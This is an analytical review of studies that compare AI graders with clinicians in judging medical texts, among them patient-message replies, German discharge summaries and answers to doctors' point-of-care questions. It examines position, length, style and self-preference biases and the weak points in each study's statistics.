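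Hao and colleagues also report that the clinicians agreed far better than the AI graders did, with alphas from 0.53 to 0.81 among the clinicians. These figures are doubtful, since every alpha is below 0.667 according to a note to the table, yet two of the clinicians' values are 0.75 and 0.81. The intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.04 to 0.22 among the clinicians and 0.21 to 0.26 among the AI graders, so by that measure the clinicians agreed no better. *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), an interim analysis of two of the clinicians, found kappas of only 0.21 to 0.32. The clinicians' agreement may be low on these measures partly because their average scores were all above 4, which leaves little variation for graders to agree about.

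### The clinicians revise their rubric

The clinicians reached their final rubric by trying out earlier versions. In the first round, two of them compared 30 pairs of replies, knowing which reply was the bot's. They found this hard because the two replies often dealt with different parts of the patient's problem. They also had no rule for a reply that was partly wrong. One liked a care-team reply except for its advice to take ibuprofen, which he would not recommend to someone with new urinary symptoms. The clinicians asked for blinding and wrote a rubric together.

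The second round, with 15 blinded pairs, showed a disagreement about what "correct" means. The bot had suggested phenazopyridine (sold as Azo), an over-the-counter drug that eases burning during urination. One clinician commented that it "isn't necessarily incorrect, I would generally recommend Flomax in my daily practice", referring to a prescription drug that improves urine flow. A grader who takes "correct" to mean factually true might accept the bot's suggestion, while one who takes it to mean what they would prescribe would mark it down, partly for following the bot's instruction to favour over-the-counter drugs. The two clinicians' average correctness scores in this round were 3.20 and 4.30 for the bot, but differed by only 0.21 for the care team.

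The final rubric defines correctness as accurate and reliable information, which is closer to the factual reading. The clinicians also replaced conciseness with clarity, and they replaced trustworthiness with empathy because they found it hard to judge what a patient would trust. The switch to empathy may have affected the result, since empathy was the only criterion on which they preferred the bot.

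For the third round, a third clinician joined and the group graded all the pairs. A senior clinician then reviewed 41 replies (about 13% of the total) on which their scores differed widely, and another senior clinician settled two more. Adjudication like this gives a study one usable score for each reply, but it doesn't make the original graders agree.

The clinicians said that the discussions made the task clearer, but the statistics don't show that their agreement improved. For correctness, the single-grader correlation fell from 0.69 in the second round to 0.17 in the third, although the rounds differed in size and participants. The AI graders received only the final wording of the rubric, without the discussions in which the clinicians worked out how to apply it.

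### What a short reply leaves to a phone call

In one published example, a patient on hormone treatment and radiation said his urine stream had weakened to a dribble at night. The care team asked whether he felt he was emptying his bladder completely and whether he had other symptoms, and promised a plan once he answered. The bot suggested drinking less before bed, bladder training, Azo and keeping a log of his symptoms. The clinicians gave the care team 5.0 on every criterion, including completeness, though its reply suggested no treatment. They gave the bot 5.0 for clarity but only 2.3 for both completeness and correctness.

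The rubric defines a complete reply as thorough and comprehensive, which the bot's list seems to fit better. A grader who doesn't expect a follow-up sees the care team's message as leaving questions unanswered, but the clinicians apparently read it as one step in a conversation. They explained that colleagues often answer only the most urgent question or ask the patient to call, and that the dataset contained none of those calls. The care team might also know the patient from earlier visits.

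The experiment widened this difference because it included only exchanges with one message and one reply, and because the bot's prompt barred it from referring patients to their provider. The bot could ask for more information but couldn't put off part of its answer until a call.

Some of the bot's low marks had a more direct clinical reason. One clinician said that the bot's general advice on another question about difficulty urinating did not mention the patient's risk of urinary retention, an emergency that can require a catheter. In the published example, the care team's question about emptying the bladder is a way to check for this danger.

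One weakness of the explanation from context is that the clinician graders hadn't heard the phone calls either. They inferred from experience that someone would follow up, and may have given colleagues credit for calls that never took place. But they didn't excuse every short reply. When a man asked whether to restart a urinary drug after cataract surgery, the care team explained how to wean himself off it. The clinicians gave that reply 3.0 for completeness and said they would not use it.

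Hao and colleagues list four difficulties the AI graders had: lack of context, insufficient specialist knowledge, trouble with "meta-tasks" and hallucination. Their 2025 article presents the same four problems, with examples, as clinicians' criticisms of the bot's replies, so the list is weak evidence about the graders.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context more directly in a Stanford study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. An AI grader looked for errors in AI-drafted replies, first with information from the patient's record and then with up to five similar past messages and local clinicians' replies to them. On 100 messages, the share of its verdicts that exactly matched a physician's error labels rose from 33% to 50%. The physician still flagged more faults in clinical reasoning, while the AI grader flagged twice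 as many in communication. The AI grader still missed violations of clinic workflow, which Chen and colleagues attribute to staff knowledge that nobody has written down.

This is good evidence that local context changes an AI grader's verdicts, although it comes from one physician's labels. It doesn't show that context would reverse a preference between human and machine replies, because the graders assessed only AI drafts. The past replies also gave the AI grader examples of how local clinicians write, so they may have corrected its stylistic preferences as well as its knowledge.

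### The explanation from style

Hao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that AI graders give higher scores to polished, structured text resembling their training data. The clarity scores support this. A missing phone call shouldn't make a message harder to understand, yet Gemini scored the bot 0.50 points higher on clarity, about the same lead as on the other three criteria (0.45 to 0.50). The clinicians saw almost no difference in clarity, and the care team's replies scored as easier to read on standard readability formulas. Such similar leads on four different criteria suggest that Gemini generally favoured the bot's replies rather than judging each criterion separately.

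Length probably isn't the reason, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the care team's 132. Self-preference can't fully explain it either, because Gemini and Llama come from different companies than the bot's model, though they may still prefer machine-written text in general. The researchers didn't test whether style was the reason, which would have required rewriting the care team's replies in the bot's style without changing their content.

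Context better explains the completeness scores, and style the clarity scores. Both could have affected the correctness scores, as could clinical errors that the AI graders missed. A general loyalty among clinicians to their colleagues' writing is a less plausible explanation. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, found that human raters, including clinicians, usually judged AI replies to be at least as empathetic as physicians' replies. In one well-known study it covers, evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of physicians'. Those physicians were answering strangers on a public internet forum, so their short replies didn't follow earlier clinic visits or phone calls. The contrast with the Mayo study fits the context explanation, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

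### Newer models and newer studies

Developers have since replaced the four AI graders (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) with much stronger models, so the size of the bot's lead in 2024 is weak evidence of how a current model would grade. Several later studies have tested parts of the design, but none seems to have repeated all of it, with clinicians and newer AI models both grading human and machine replies to the same patients.

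Clinicians and AI graders also disagree about completeness when no hidden phone call is involved. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI graders, including GPT-5 Mini, with clinicians on 540 chatbot answers to stand-alone questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The AI graders had a 49% to 56% chance of scoring a complete answer above an incomplete one, compared with 50% for guessing. When clinicians and AI graders both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time across these answers and a second, larger set. In one case, a clinician wanted the answer to warn a pregnant woman about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the AI grader wanted a list of reasons to stop exercising. Most of the AI graders' false alarms were about gaps that the clinicians considered non-essential.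 Clinicians and AI graders therefore seem to have different standards of completeness, apart from any difference in what they know about the patient.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Drafts by three small models without special adaptation covered only 26% to 31% of the content of the clinicians' replies. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information. In the Mayo example, the care team earned full marks for asking.

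At Mayo, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to grade newer systems' draft replies to 51 patient messages (*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*). The clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts written with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no editing. They agreed least about correctness, with an average kappa of 0.25. No AI system graded the drafts, and no one graded the care team's replies. The study also excluded messages that depended on earlier conversations the models couldn't see, so the 70% doesn't apply to exchanges where missing context would matter most.

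## German hospital documents: AI graders lean towards machine-written text

The Mayo researchers suspected that AI graders reward polished, machine-like writing, but they didn't test this. Pakull and colleagues at University Hospital Essen came closer to testing it in an audit published in November 2026. They showed AI graders pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a machine, in both orders. They also had the graders assess three other kinds of German hospital document, and worked out which conclusions would change if an AI grader replaced the hospital's experts.

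### Four sets of documents, six AI graders

The experts had graded all the texts for earlier studies, so every AI grader was compared with the same expert grades on the same texts. The last column of the table shows how much the experts agreed with one another, measured with Gwet's coefficient.

| Documents | Author | Experts | Format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Qwen3-235B | 3 or 4 clinicians, 7 criteria | Pointwise | 0.96 |
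| 97 summaries of nursing records | Qwen3-235B | At least 4 raters, 10 criteria | Pointwise | 0.80 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | A doctor and Qwen3-235B | 4 clinicians, 5 criteria | Pairwise | 0.78 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Llama 3.3 | 2 oncologists | Pass-or-fail | 0.89 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B also served as one of the six graders. The other five were a version of the same model that reasons before answering, a smaller Qwen model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's Magistral Small, and Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training. Pakull and colleagues chose only open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies. The models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to newer or commercial ones.

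Each model graded the texts in three set-ups: with the rubric alone, with the experts' codebook rules added, and with examples of graded texts added. In a fourth, an AI jury took the majority verdict of three of the models. Every grader judged every text three times.

### Position bias and identity bias

Showing a grader each pair in both orders separates position bias from a preference for one of the texts. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into four outcomes. Choosing the human text or the machine text both times shows a preference for that text, while choosing the first or the last text both times shows position bias.

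In Essen, the share of verdicts that flipped when the order of the summaries changed ranged from 17% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 34% for MedGemma. For every grader, more verdicts flipped towards the machine's summary than towards the doctor's, with odds ratios from 2.6 for gpt-oss to 13.8 for MedGemma. Pakull and colleagues take this as evidence of identity bias, a preference for machine-written text as such.

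The odds ratios may largely measure position bias instead. MedGemma flipped towards the machine in 32% of cases and towards the doctor in 2%. If a flip means the change in verdict when the doctor's summary moves from first place to second, then a grader that flips towards the machine has picked the first text both times. MedGemma's accuracy supports this reading, since it matched the experts, who mostly preferred the doctors' summaries, in 54% of cases when the doctor's summary came first and in only 30% when it came second.

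Two invented graders, each judging 100 pairs in both orders, show why the odds ratio can mislead.

| | Favours the first text | Favours machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's summary both times | 33 | 10 |
| Machine's summary both times | 33 | 80 |
| First summary both times | 32 | 5 |
| Last summary both times | 2 | 5 |
| Verdicts that flip | 34% | 10% |
| Flips to machine ÷ flips to doctor | 16 | 1 |
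| All votes for the doctor's summary | 50% | 15% |

The grader that favours the first text has no preference for machine writing, yet it flips towards the machine 16 times as often as towards the doctor. The grader that strongly favours machine text flips in both directions equally often. The share of all votes across both orders (bottom row) measures identity bias better, because a grader that always picks the first text gives the doctor and the machine one vote each per pair. Pakull and colleagues also use this share to estimate identity preference.

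Position bias varies between models and tests. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost none in five general-purpose models, with a score of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But those models were comparing two identical answers and could call a tie, which is easier than choosing between two different summaries of similar quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports position bias above 0.10 in two graders in commercial use. Both gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

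### Replacing the experts on paired summaries

In a decision-impact analysis, Pakull and colleagues treated the experts' verdicts as correct, replaced them with an AI grader's, and counted the conclusions that changed. They used one well-performing grader for each format. For scores and pairs, this was gpt-oss with examples in the prompt, though they stress that several other graders performed about equally well.

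The 35 pairs and five criteria make 175 comparisons. The experts preferred the doctor's summary in 84.6% of them (148) and the machine's in 7.4% (13), with ties in 8.0% (14). The AI grader also favoured the doctor's summary, but by less, choosing it in 66.3% (116) and the machine's in 33.7% (59), with no ties. Pakull and colleagues write that every AI grader favoured machine text, but for gpt-oss with examples this can be true only relative to the experts. The doctors' lead was probably smaller without the examples, which had raised the model's accuracy by 14 points.

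The AI grader's result differed from the experts' in 73 comparisons (41.7%, 95% confidence interval 27% to 58%). Fourteen of these were expert ties, because the AI grader always named a winner. For the totals to add up, the AI grader must have switched the win from the doctor to the machine in 46 to 52 of the other 59, and from the machine to the doctor in 7 to 13. It therefore overturned at least 7 of the 13 wins the experts had given the machine, which a bias towards machine text cannot explain.

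Much of the disagreement looks random. A grader that ignored the texts and picked the doctor's summary two-thirds of the time would have matched the experts in about 58.6% of comparisons, and gpt-oss matched them in 58.3%. For these totals, Cohen's kappa is about zero and Gwet's coefficient is about 0.48. With so few machine wins, the data can hardly show whether the AI grader recognises when the machine wrote the better summary.

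Random errors also pull a preference towards 50%, because a grader choosing at random would pick the doctor's summary half the time. A fall from 85% to 66% therefore doesn't by itself prove a bias towards machine text. The Essen data are compatible with identity bias, but they are weaker evidence for it than the odds ratios suggest.

The experts may have leaned towards human-written text. One of the five criteria, "human-written", apparently asked which summary read like a person's work. The experts agreed most on this criterion (0.93), so they could probably tell the doctors' summaries from the model's, even though the model had been told to match the doctors' style. Recognising a colleague's writing could have influenced their verdicts on the other four criteria. However, even on those four, the experts preferred the doctors' summaries in at least 113 of 140 comparisons (81%).

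Clinicians also preferred human-written answers to Rwandan health workers' questions. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for these answers as for machine-written ones. Some of that difference could be because the human answers were better.

Clinical utility had the most changed winners of any Essen criterion, 19 of 35. It is also the criterion closest to what a hospital wants to know when choosing a system.

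### Scores that were too high or too low

On the pointwise tasks, gpt-oss put 57.2% of its scores in a different category from the experts' (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). On each criterion, most errors were in the same direction. The largest average error was for succinctness in the report summaries, which gpt-oss scored 1.31 points too high on a five-point scale. The table shows its average error on five other criteria.

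| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

Pakull and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priorities. A grader's preference for longer texts could explain both the high marks for succinctness and the low marks for thoroughness. The inflated accuracy scores matter more, because a hospital that trusted them would overestimate how safe the summaries are.

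The level shift differs by criterion, so a total score would hide much of the problem because the errors cancel out. A hospital could correct a constant shift, but only for the kind of document on which it had measured the shift. For example, a correction for usefulness based on the report summaries would make the nursing scores less accurate.

Replacing the panel with a single clinician would also change some categories, so the 57.2% needs a human comparison, and average error gives a rough one. On the report summaries, every AI grader had a larger error than the human benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, where the experts agreed less, the benchmark was 0.82 points and most AI graders had about the same error.

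Many of the changed categories hardly affected the agreement statistics, which reached 0.87 for the best AI graders. The coefficient for five-point scores penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference still gets 1 − (1/4)² = 94% of full credit. An AI grader can score most texts one point too high and still appear to agree well with the experts.

### Missed errors and false alarms

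For the letters to cancer patients, the most important figure is recall, the share of faulty sections that a grader finds. Qwen3-235B with the codebook rules had the highest recall, at 90%. It missed about 10% (confidence interval 5% to 18%) of the sections in which an oncologist had marked a major or critical error. MedGemma with the same rules had a recall of only 13%.

A grader can raise its recall by flagging more text. Qwen3-235B had the highest recall but the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists, 0.52 compared with a median of 0.84 across all set-ups. Pakull and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a high rate of false alarms.

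For example, if 90 of 700 sections were faulty, a grader with 90% recall and an agreement of 0.52 would find 81 of them and also flag about 200 sound sections. Staff would have to check about 280 sections instead of 700, and nine faulty ones would go unchecked. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each check takes and how much harm a missed error can do.

The version of the model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the faulty sections. Pakull and colleagues conclude that such graders could select texts for experts to review but shouldn't work unsupervised.

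### When the experts are unanimous

Pakull and colleagues also report that AI graders and experts disagreed most on the texts where the experts agreed most, but this finding depends on how the researchers measured disagreement. It would be worrying if it held, since clinicians have the least reason to question a grader on a clear case.

They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of scores. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, in the usual units, 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose an AI grader gives a summary 5 and all four experts give it 4. The distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give 3, 4, 4 and 5, their median is still 4 and the AI grader is still one point too high. But it now matches one expert, so the divergence falls to 0.55.

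The researchers acknowledge that the measure is stricter where experts agree. The average error in points, which is not stricter in this way, fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose, so by that measure the AI graders were a little closer to the experts on the clear cases. On paired summaries, accuracy also rose sharply between the most disputed cases and those with moderate agreement, then levelled off.

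Reporting unanimous cases separately is still useful, because when all the experts give a summary 4, a grader's score of 5 is fairly clearly a mistake. On a disputed summary, the same score may be a reasonable opinion.

### Rules and examples in the prompt

In Essen, adding codebook rules that defined each criterion in more detail increased every model's average scoring error, although researchers often add such detail to improve AI graders. The error rose by 0.015 points for MedGemma and 0.25 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, assuming that the audit's "percentage points" are hundredths of a score point. Adding examples significantly reduced the error for three models, by 0.055 to 0.08 points, and slightly increased it for one.

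Examples also improved the accuracy of all six models on the paired summaries, though the gain was statistically significant for only two. Rules helped some models and hurt others. They raised four models' recall of errors in letters by 7 to 10 points but lowered MedGemma's by about 10. Examples raised one model's recall on this task by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved all three formats for any model, and the AI jury brought no measurable gain.

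Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override a model's existing understanding of words such as "thorough", while examples refine it. They didn't test this explanation, but *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a similar problem with notes of doctors' appointments. Clinicians readily accept paraphrase and inference in a note, but an AI grader strictly instructed to accept only what the transcript supports may not. If a patient says that climbing stairs leaves her gasping and the note records "breathlessness on exertion", such a grader could wrongly flag the symptom as invented because of its instructions rather than any lack of medical knowledge.

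Examples don't always help AI graders. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of English record summaries in which adding several examples made GPT-4o and other models worse graders. In Essen, examples also made some graders less consistent between runs, including gpt-oss on the five-point scores. A hospital would need to test its own combination of model, prompt and document before relying on it.

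### Self-recognition or style?

Qwen3-235B wrote the machine summaries and also graded them, so it might have recognised and favoured its own work. Pakull and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because other models flipped towards the machine text more often than Qwen3-235B did. They think AI graders share a bias towards surface features of machine writing.

Their argument relies on the flips, which may mostly reflect position bias. When the doctor's summary came first, Qwen3-235B had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 44%, so it may have somewhat preferred its own writing. But self-recognition can't explain a lean in MedGemma or gpt-oss, which didn't write any of the summaries. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues also found that AI graders' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which source had produced the answer.

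Better evidence for a general lean towards machine-written text comes from outside medicine. Fang and colleagues had nine small models compare human and machine summaries of news stories and how-to articles, showing each pair in both orders. Whichever position the models favoured, they rarely chose the human summary in both orders. Their lean towards the machine summaries was weaker when those summaries shared more phrases with the human ones. All the summaries were about 100 words long, so the models must have responded to something in the wording or content rather than to length. No people judged the summaries for comparison, so the machine summaries may have been better.

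### Experiments on format and length

To isolate the effect of format, Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five AI graders chose markdown much more often than prose. Their style bias, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, while the fifth grader, GPT-4o, had a bias of 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, and the same four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The questions weren't medical, but a hospital comparing a formatted AI draft with a doctor's plain paragraph could have the same problem.

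The effect of length depended more on the model. Soumik padded answers to almost three times their original length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded versions, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. When Soumik cut an answer short so that it was incomplete, all five models, including the three that tended to prefer padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

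*The Unreliable Judges*, a comparison of six AI graders with 71 human experts on clinical questions, provides more direct evidence about medicine. The AI graders favoured machine-written answers, although neither they nor the experts could reliably tell who had written what. The AI graders' scores rose with answer length, while the experts' did not. The researchers then altered the activity inside an AI grader to change its response to wordiness, and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of the bias. When they paired answers with the wrong questions, long answers kept their high scores but short ones did not. A preference for completeness can't explain this, because a long answer to the wrong question isn't complete.

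Not every study finds such an effect. *Reliability without Validity* used a single pairwise rubric and measured a length bias below 0.011 in all its graders. The size of the bias may depend on the rubric as well as the model.

The models that graded the Rwandan answers also differed widely in how much they favoured length. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.11 for MedGemma, 1.20 for GPT-5, 1.98 for gpt-oss, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, compared with 1.20 for the clinicians. Williams and colleagues found that every AI grader except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, but found no such pattern for missing information. This fits the Essen results, in which gpt-oss gave wordy summaries high marks for succinctness and marked them down for thoroughness.

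These odds ratios are correlations, and longer answers may contain more useful information. The same caution applies to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher out of eight. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes that healthcare graders keep the correlation between score and length below 0.2, so that length explains less than 4% of the variation in scores. The review restricts this test to texts of controlled quality, which is essential because a grader could otherwise fail for rewarding more complete answers.

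Some benchmarks now correct for length. In HealthBench Professional, an AI grader checks medical answers against written criteria. Its length-adjusted score deducts 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this correction reverses the order of two leading models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 67.94 to 57.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 62.36 to 59.08. These deductions imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100.

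A fixed deduction penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding, so the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily right. The deduction could also reward a short but dangerous answer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) guards against this by giving any answer with a safety-critical error a score of zero.

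## Answers to doctors' questions: AI models that grade their own work

In the Essen documents, the main suspicion was that AI graders favour text because a machine wrote it. When machines wrote all the answers, that bias can't decide which one wins, but a grader may still favour its own model's answers. Feng and colleagues set up such a case in June 2026, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Physicians compared four AI systems' answers to real questions from doctors, and three of the four systems then graded the same answers.

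### 149 physicians compare four systems

OpenEvidence is a specialised AI tool that many American doctors use to look up medical evidence. Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that physicians typed into it during one week, and reworded them lightly to protect privacy. One doctor asked whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy, and another asked at what size a lung nodule counts as a mass. The researchers put the questions to OpenEvidence and to three general-purpose models with web search, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They published the questions, answers and ratings as Real-POCQi.

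The graders were 149 practising US physicians, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty without knowing which systems had written them. They said which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria, with win differences ranging from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality. GPT-5.5 came last on all five. Gemini and Claude were in between, only 0.6 points apart on accuracy.

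GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude then graded the same pairs on the same criteria. Feng and colleagues report that the AI graders' rankings generally matched the physicians' on the best system but not on the order of the others. The average Kendall's tau with the physicians was −0.200 for GPT-5.5, 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.067 for an AI jury that combined all three.

### How far one swap moves the correlation

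Four systems make only six pairs. If a grader swaps two neighbours in the physicians' ranking, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau falls from 1 to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The physicians barely separated Claude from Gemini on accuracy, so a third of a point of tau on that measure depends on an ordering that is close to random.

The published figures are consistent with averages over the five criteria, which together have 30 pairs. If they are averages, each reversed pair lowers the figure by 2/30, or 0.067. This implies that the three graders reversed 18, 8 and 11 pairs, and the jury reversed 16. The jury's result would have been positive with two fewer reversals, so its minus sign means little.

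However, agreeing on the winner should have raised the graders' scores, because three of the six pairs include OpenEvidence. A grader that put OpenEvidence first and ordered the rest at random would average 0.5, and all three AI graders scored below that. A grader that put OpenEvidence first on every criterion could reverse at most 15 of the 30 pairs. The grader with 18 reversals and the jury with 16 must therefore have ranked another system first on at least one criterion.

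Of the 149 physicians, 100 saw only the text of the answers and 49 also saw the citations. The two groups' win differences ranked the systems differently in 5 of the 30 pairs, for an average tau of 0.67. Most of the differences involved GPT-5.5, which rose to second place on verifiability when its citations were visible. Even with different displays, the two groups agreed with each other more than any AI grader agreed with the physicians.

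Self-preference could explain part of the AI graders' disagreement. If a grader matched the physicians' ranking except that it moved GPT-5.5 from last place to second, it would reverse two pairs and its tau would fall to 0.33. Feng and colleagues found that self-preference was strongest on accuracy, where it could do the most harm.

### Longer answers did better with physicians too

The AI graders agreed most with the physicians on completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. The table shows the physicians' win differences, in percentage points, when a system's answer was longer or shorter than its competitor's.

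| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 | 54.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 | 29.2 | −41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 | 16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 | 18.4 | −37.1 |

A longer answer can reasonably be more complete, but it isn't automatically more accurate. Yet the accuracy scores also differ by 19 to 32 points. Part of this difference may come from the match-ups, because a system faces different competitors when its answer is the shorter one. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its overall win.

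In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect among 357 clinicians who asked their own questions and voted on answers from 12 models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Once the researchers accounted for which model had written each answer and how it was formatted, length no longer predicted the votes, but bold type and lists still did. The clinicians may still have favoured length, because if a model always writes long answers, the analysis could attribute the resulting votes to the model's general quality.

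### Who answered the survey, and who paid

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The company also helped plan the data collection, ran it and paid the participants. None of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and the statistician settled the analysis plan in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but we don't know how the other 98.8% of physicians would have voted.

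Physicians who had never had an OpenEvidence account gave it a win difference of 23 points on accuracy, compared with 34 among its users, so customer loyalty doesn't account for the result. The choice of questions may matter more, because doctors probably send OpenEvidence the kind of question it answers well. Its lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points on 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with written grading criteria.

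Feng and colleagues used a loose definition of agreement between physicians. Two ratings agreed if they were no more than one step apart on the five-step scale, which would happen 52% of the time if both were chosen at random. The 620 questions received an average of only 1.9 ratings each, spread over six possible pairs of systems. These ratings are enough to rank the four systems but too few to determine which answer to a particular question was better.

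### A study in which the general models won

Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, which *Nature Medicine* published the same month. In that study, 12 physicians rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had put to the hospital's own version of ChatGPT. Dennstädt reports in *Medicine* that, on a scale of 1 to 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.54, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.52 and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24.

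Both panels were blinded, so knowing the brand can't explain why they picked opposite winners, but almost everything else differed. Each of the 12 physicians supplied about 150 of the 1,800 ratings, so one person's taste counted for far more than in the panel of 149. All 12 came from one institution, and Feng and colleagues know of no attempt to match them to questions from their specialties. They scored each answer separately on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The larger panel compared answers side by side, and two of its five criteria, source quality and verifiability, suit a tool built around citations. The panels also rated different versions of GPT and Claude.

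The mix of questions alone could reverse the result. Suppose OpenEvidence wins 65% of comparisons on simple look-ups and 35% on difficult cases. It would win 59% of comparisons in a test with 80% look-ups but only 41% in a test with 20% look-ups, even with the same answers and graders. Some doctors divide their questions this way. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician and researcher Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence for a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

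The NYU researchers also used HealthBench questions, but had a panel of three AI models grade the answers. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench questions. This looks like another reversal between clinicians and AI graders, though the two studies used different question samples, different grading formats and mostly different model versions.

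Commercial interests complicate both results. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence demanded that the journal retract the NYU study, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests.

Other comparisons have had different winners. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* describes a blinded rating at several centres in which ChatGPT-5 Thinking did better than OpenEvidence. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians preferred the company's own DoxGPT to competitors that included OpenEvidence. But in 67% of those comparisons, they rated the answers "nearly the same" or one only a "bit better". When answers are that close, a slightly different panel or set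 of questions can easily change the ranking.

### GPT-4o and the doctors in CLEVER

Disagreement between an AI grader and doctors doesn't by itself establish self-preference, though researchers often suspect it. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared GPT-4o with two medical models made by John Snow Labs, the company behind the study. For the factuality of summaries, the doctors preferred the company's small model in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. GPT-4o then ranked the same outputs, including its own, and its rankings differed considerably from the doctors'.

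The article is inconsistent about which answers GPT-4o favoured. One paragraph refers to a preference for the small medical model even when GPT-4o was the grader. The next suggests that GPT-4o recognised and favoured its own answers. Both could be true if GPT-4o ranked the medical model first, but less often than the doctors did. Even then, the difference might have come from the doctors favouring the company's model, rather than from GPT-4o favouring its own answers.

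The company had an interest in the outcome, and the article describes the doctors as its employees in one place and as external contractors in another. The doctors were blinded, but the small model's training had emphasised brevity, and conciseness was one of the three criteria. On factuality, the intraclass correlation for a single doctor was 0.08 to 0.14 in the two versions that adjust for some raters being stricter than others, so the doctors' factuality ratings are a weak standard for judging whether GPT-4o was biased. No other AI model graded the answers, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o rated its own answers more generously than another model would have.

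### Separating self-preference from quality

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a grader ranks its own answer above a competitor's. This mixes bias with quality, because the best model in a test should rank its own answers higher even if it is unbiased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead takes the grader's score for its own answer and subtracts a trusted score for the same answer. This removes the effect of quality but not of the grader's overall severity, so a grader that gives every answer one point too many will seem to favour itself.

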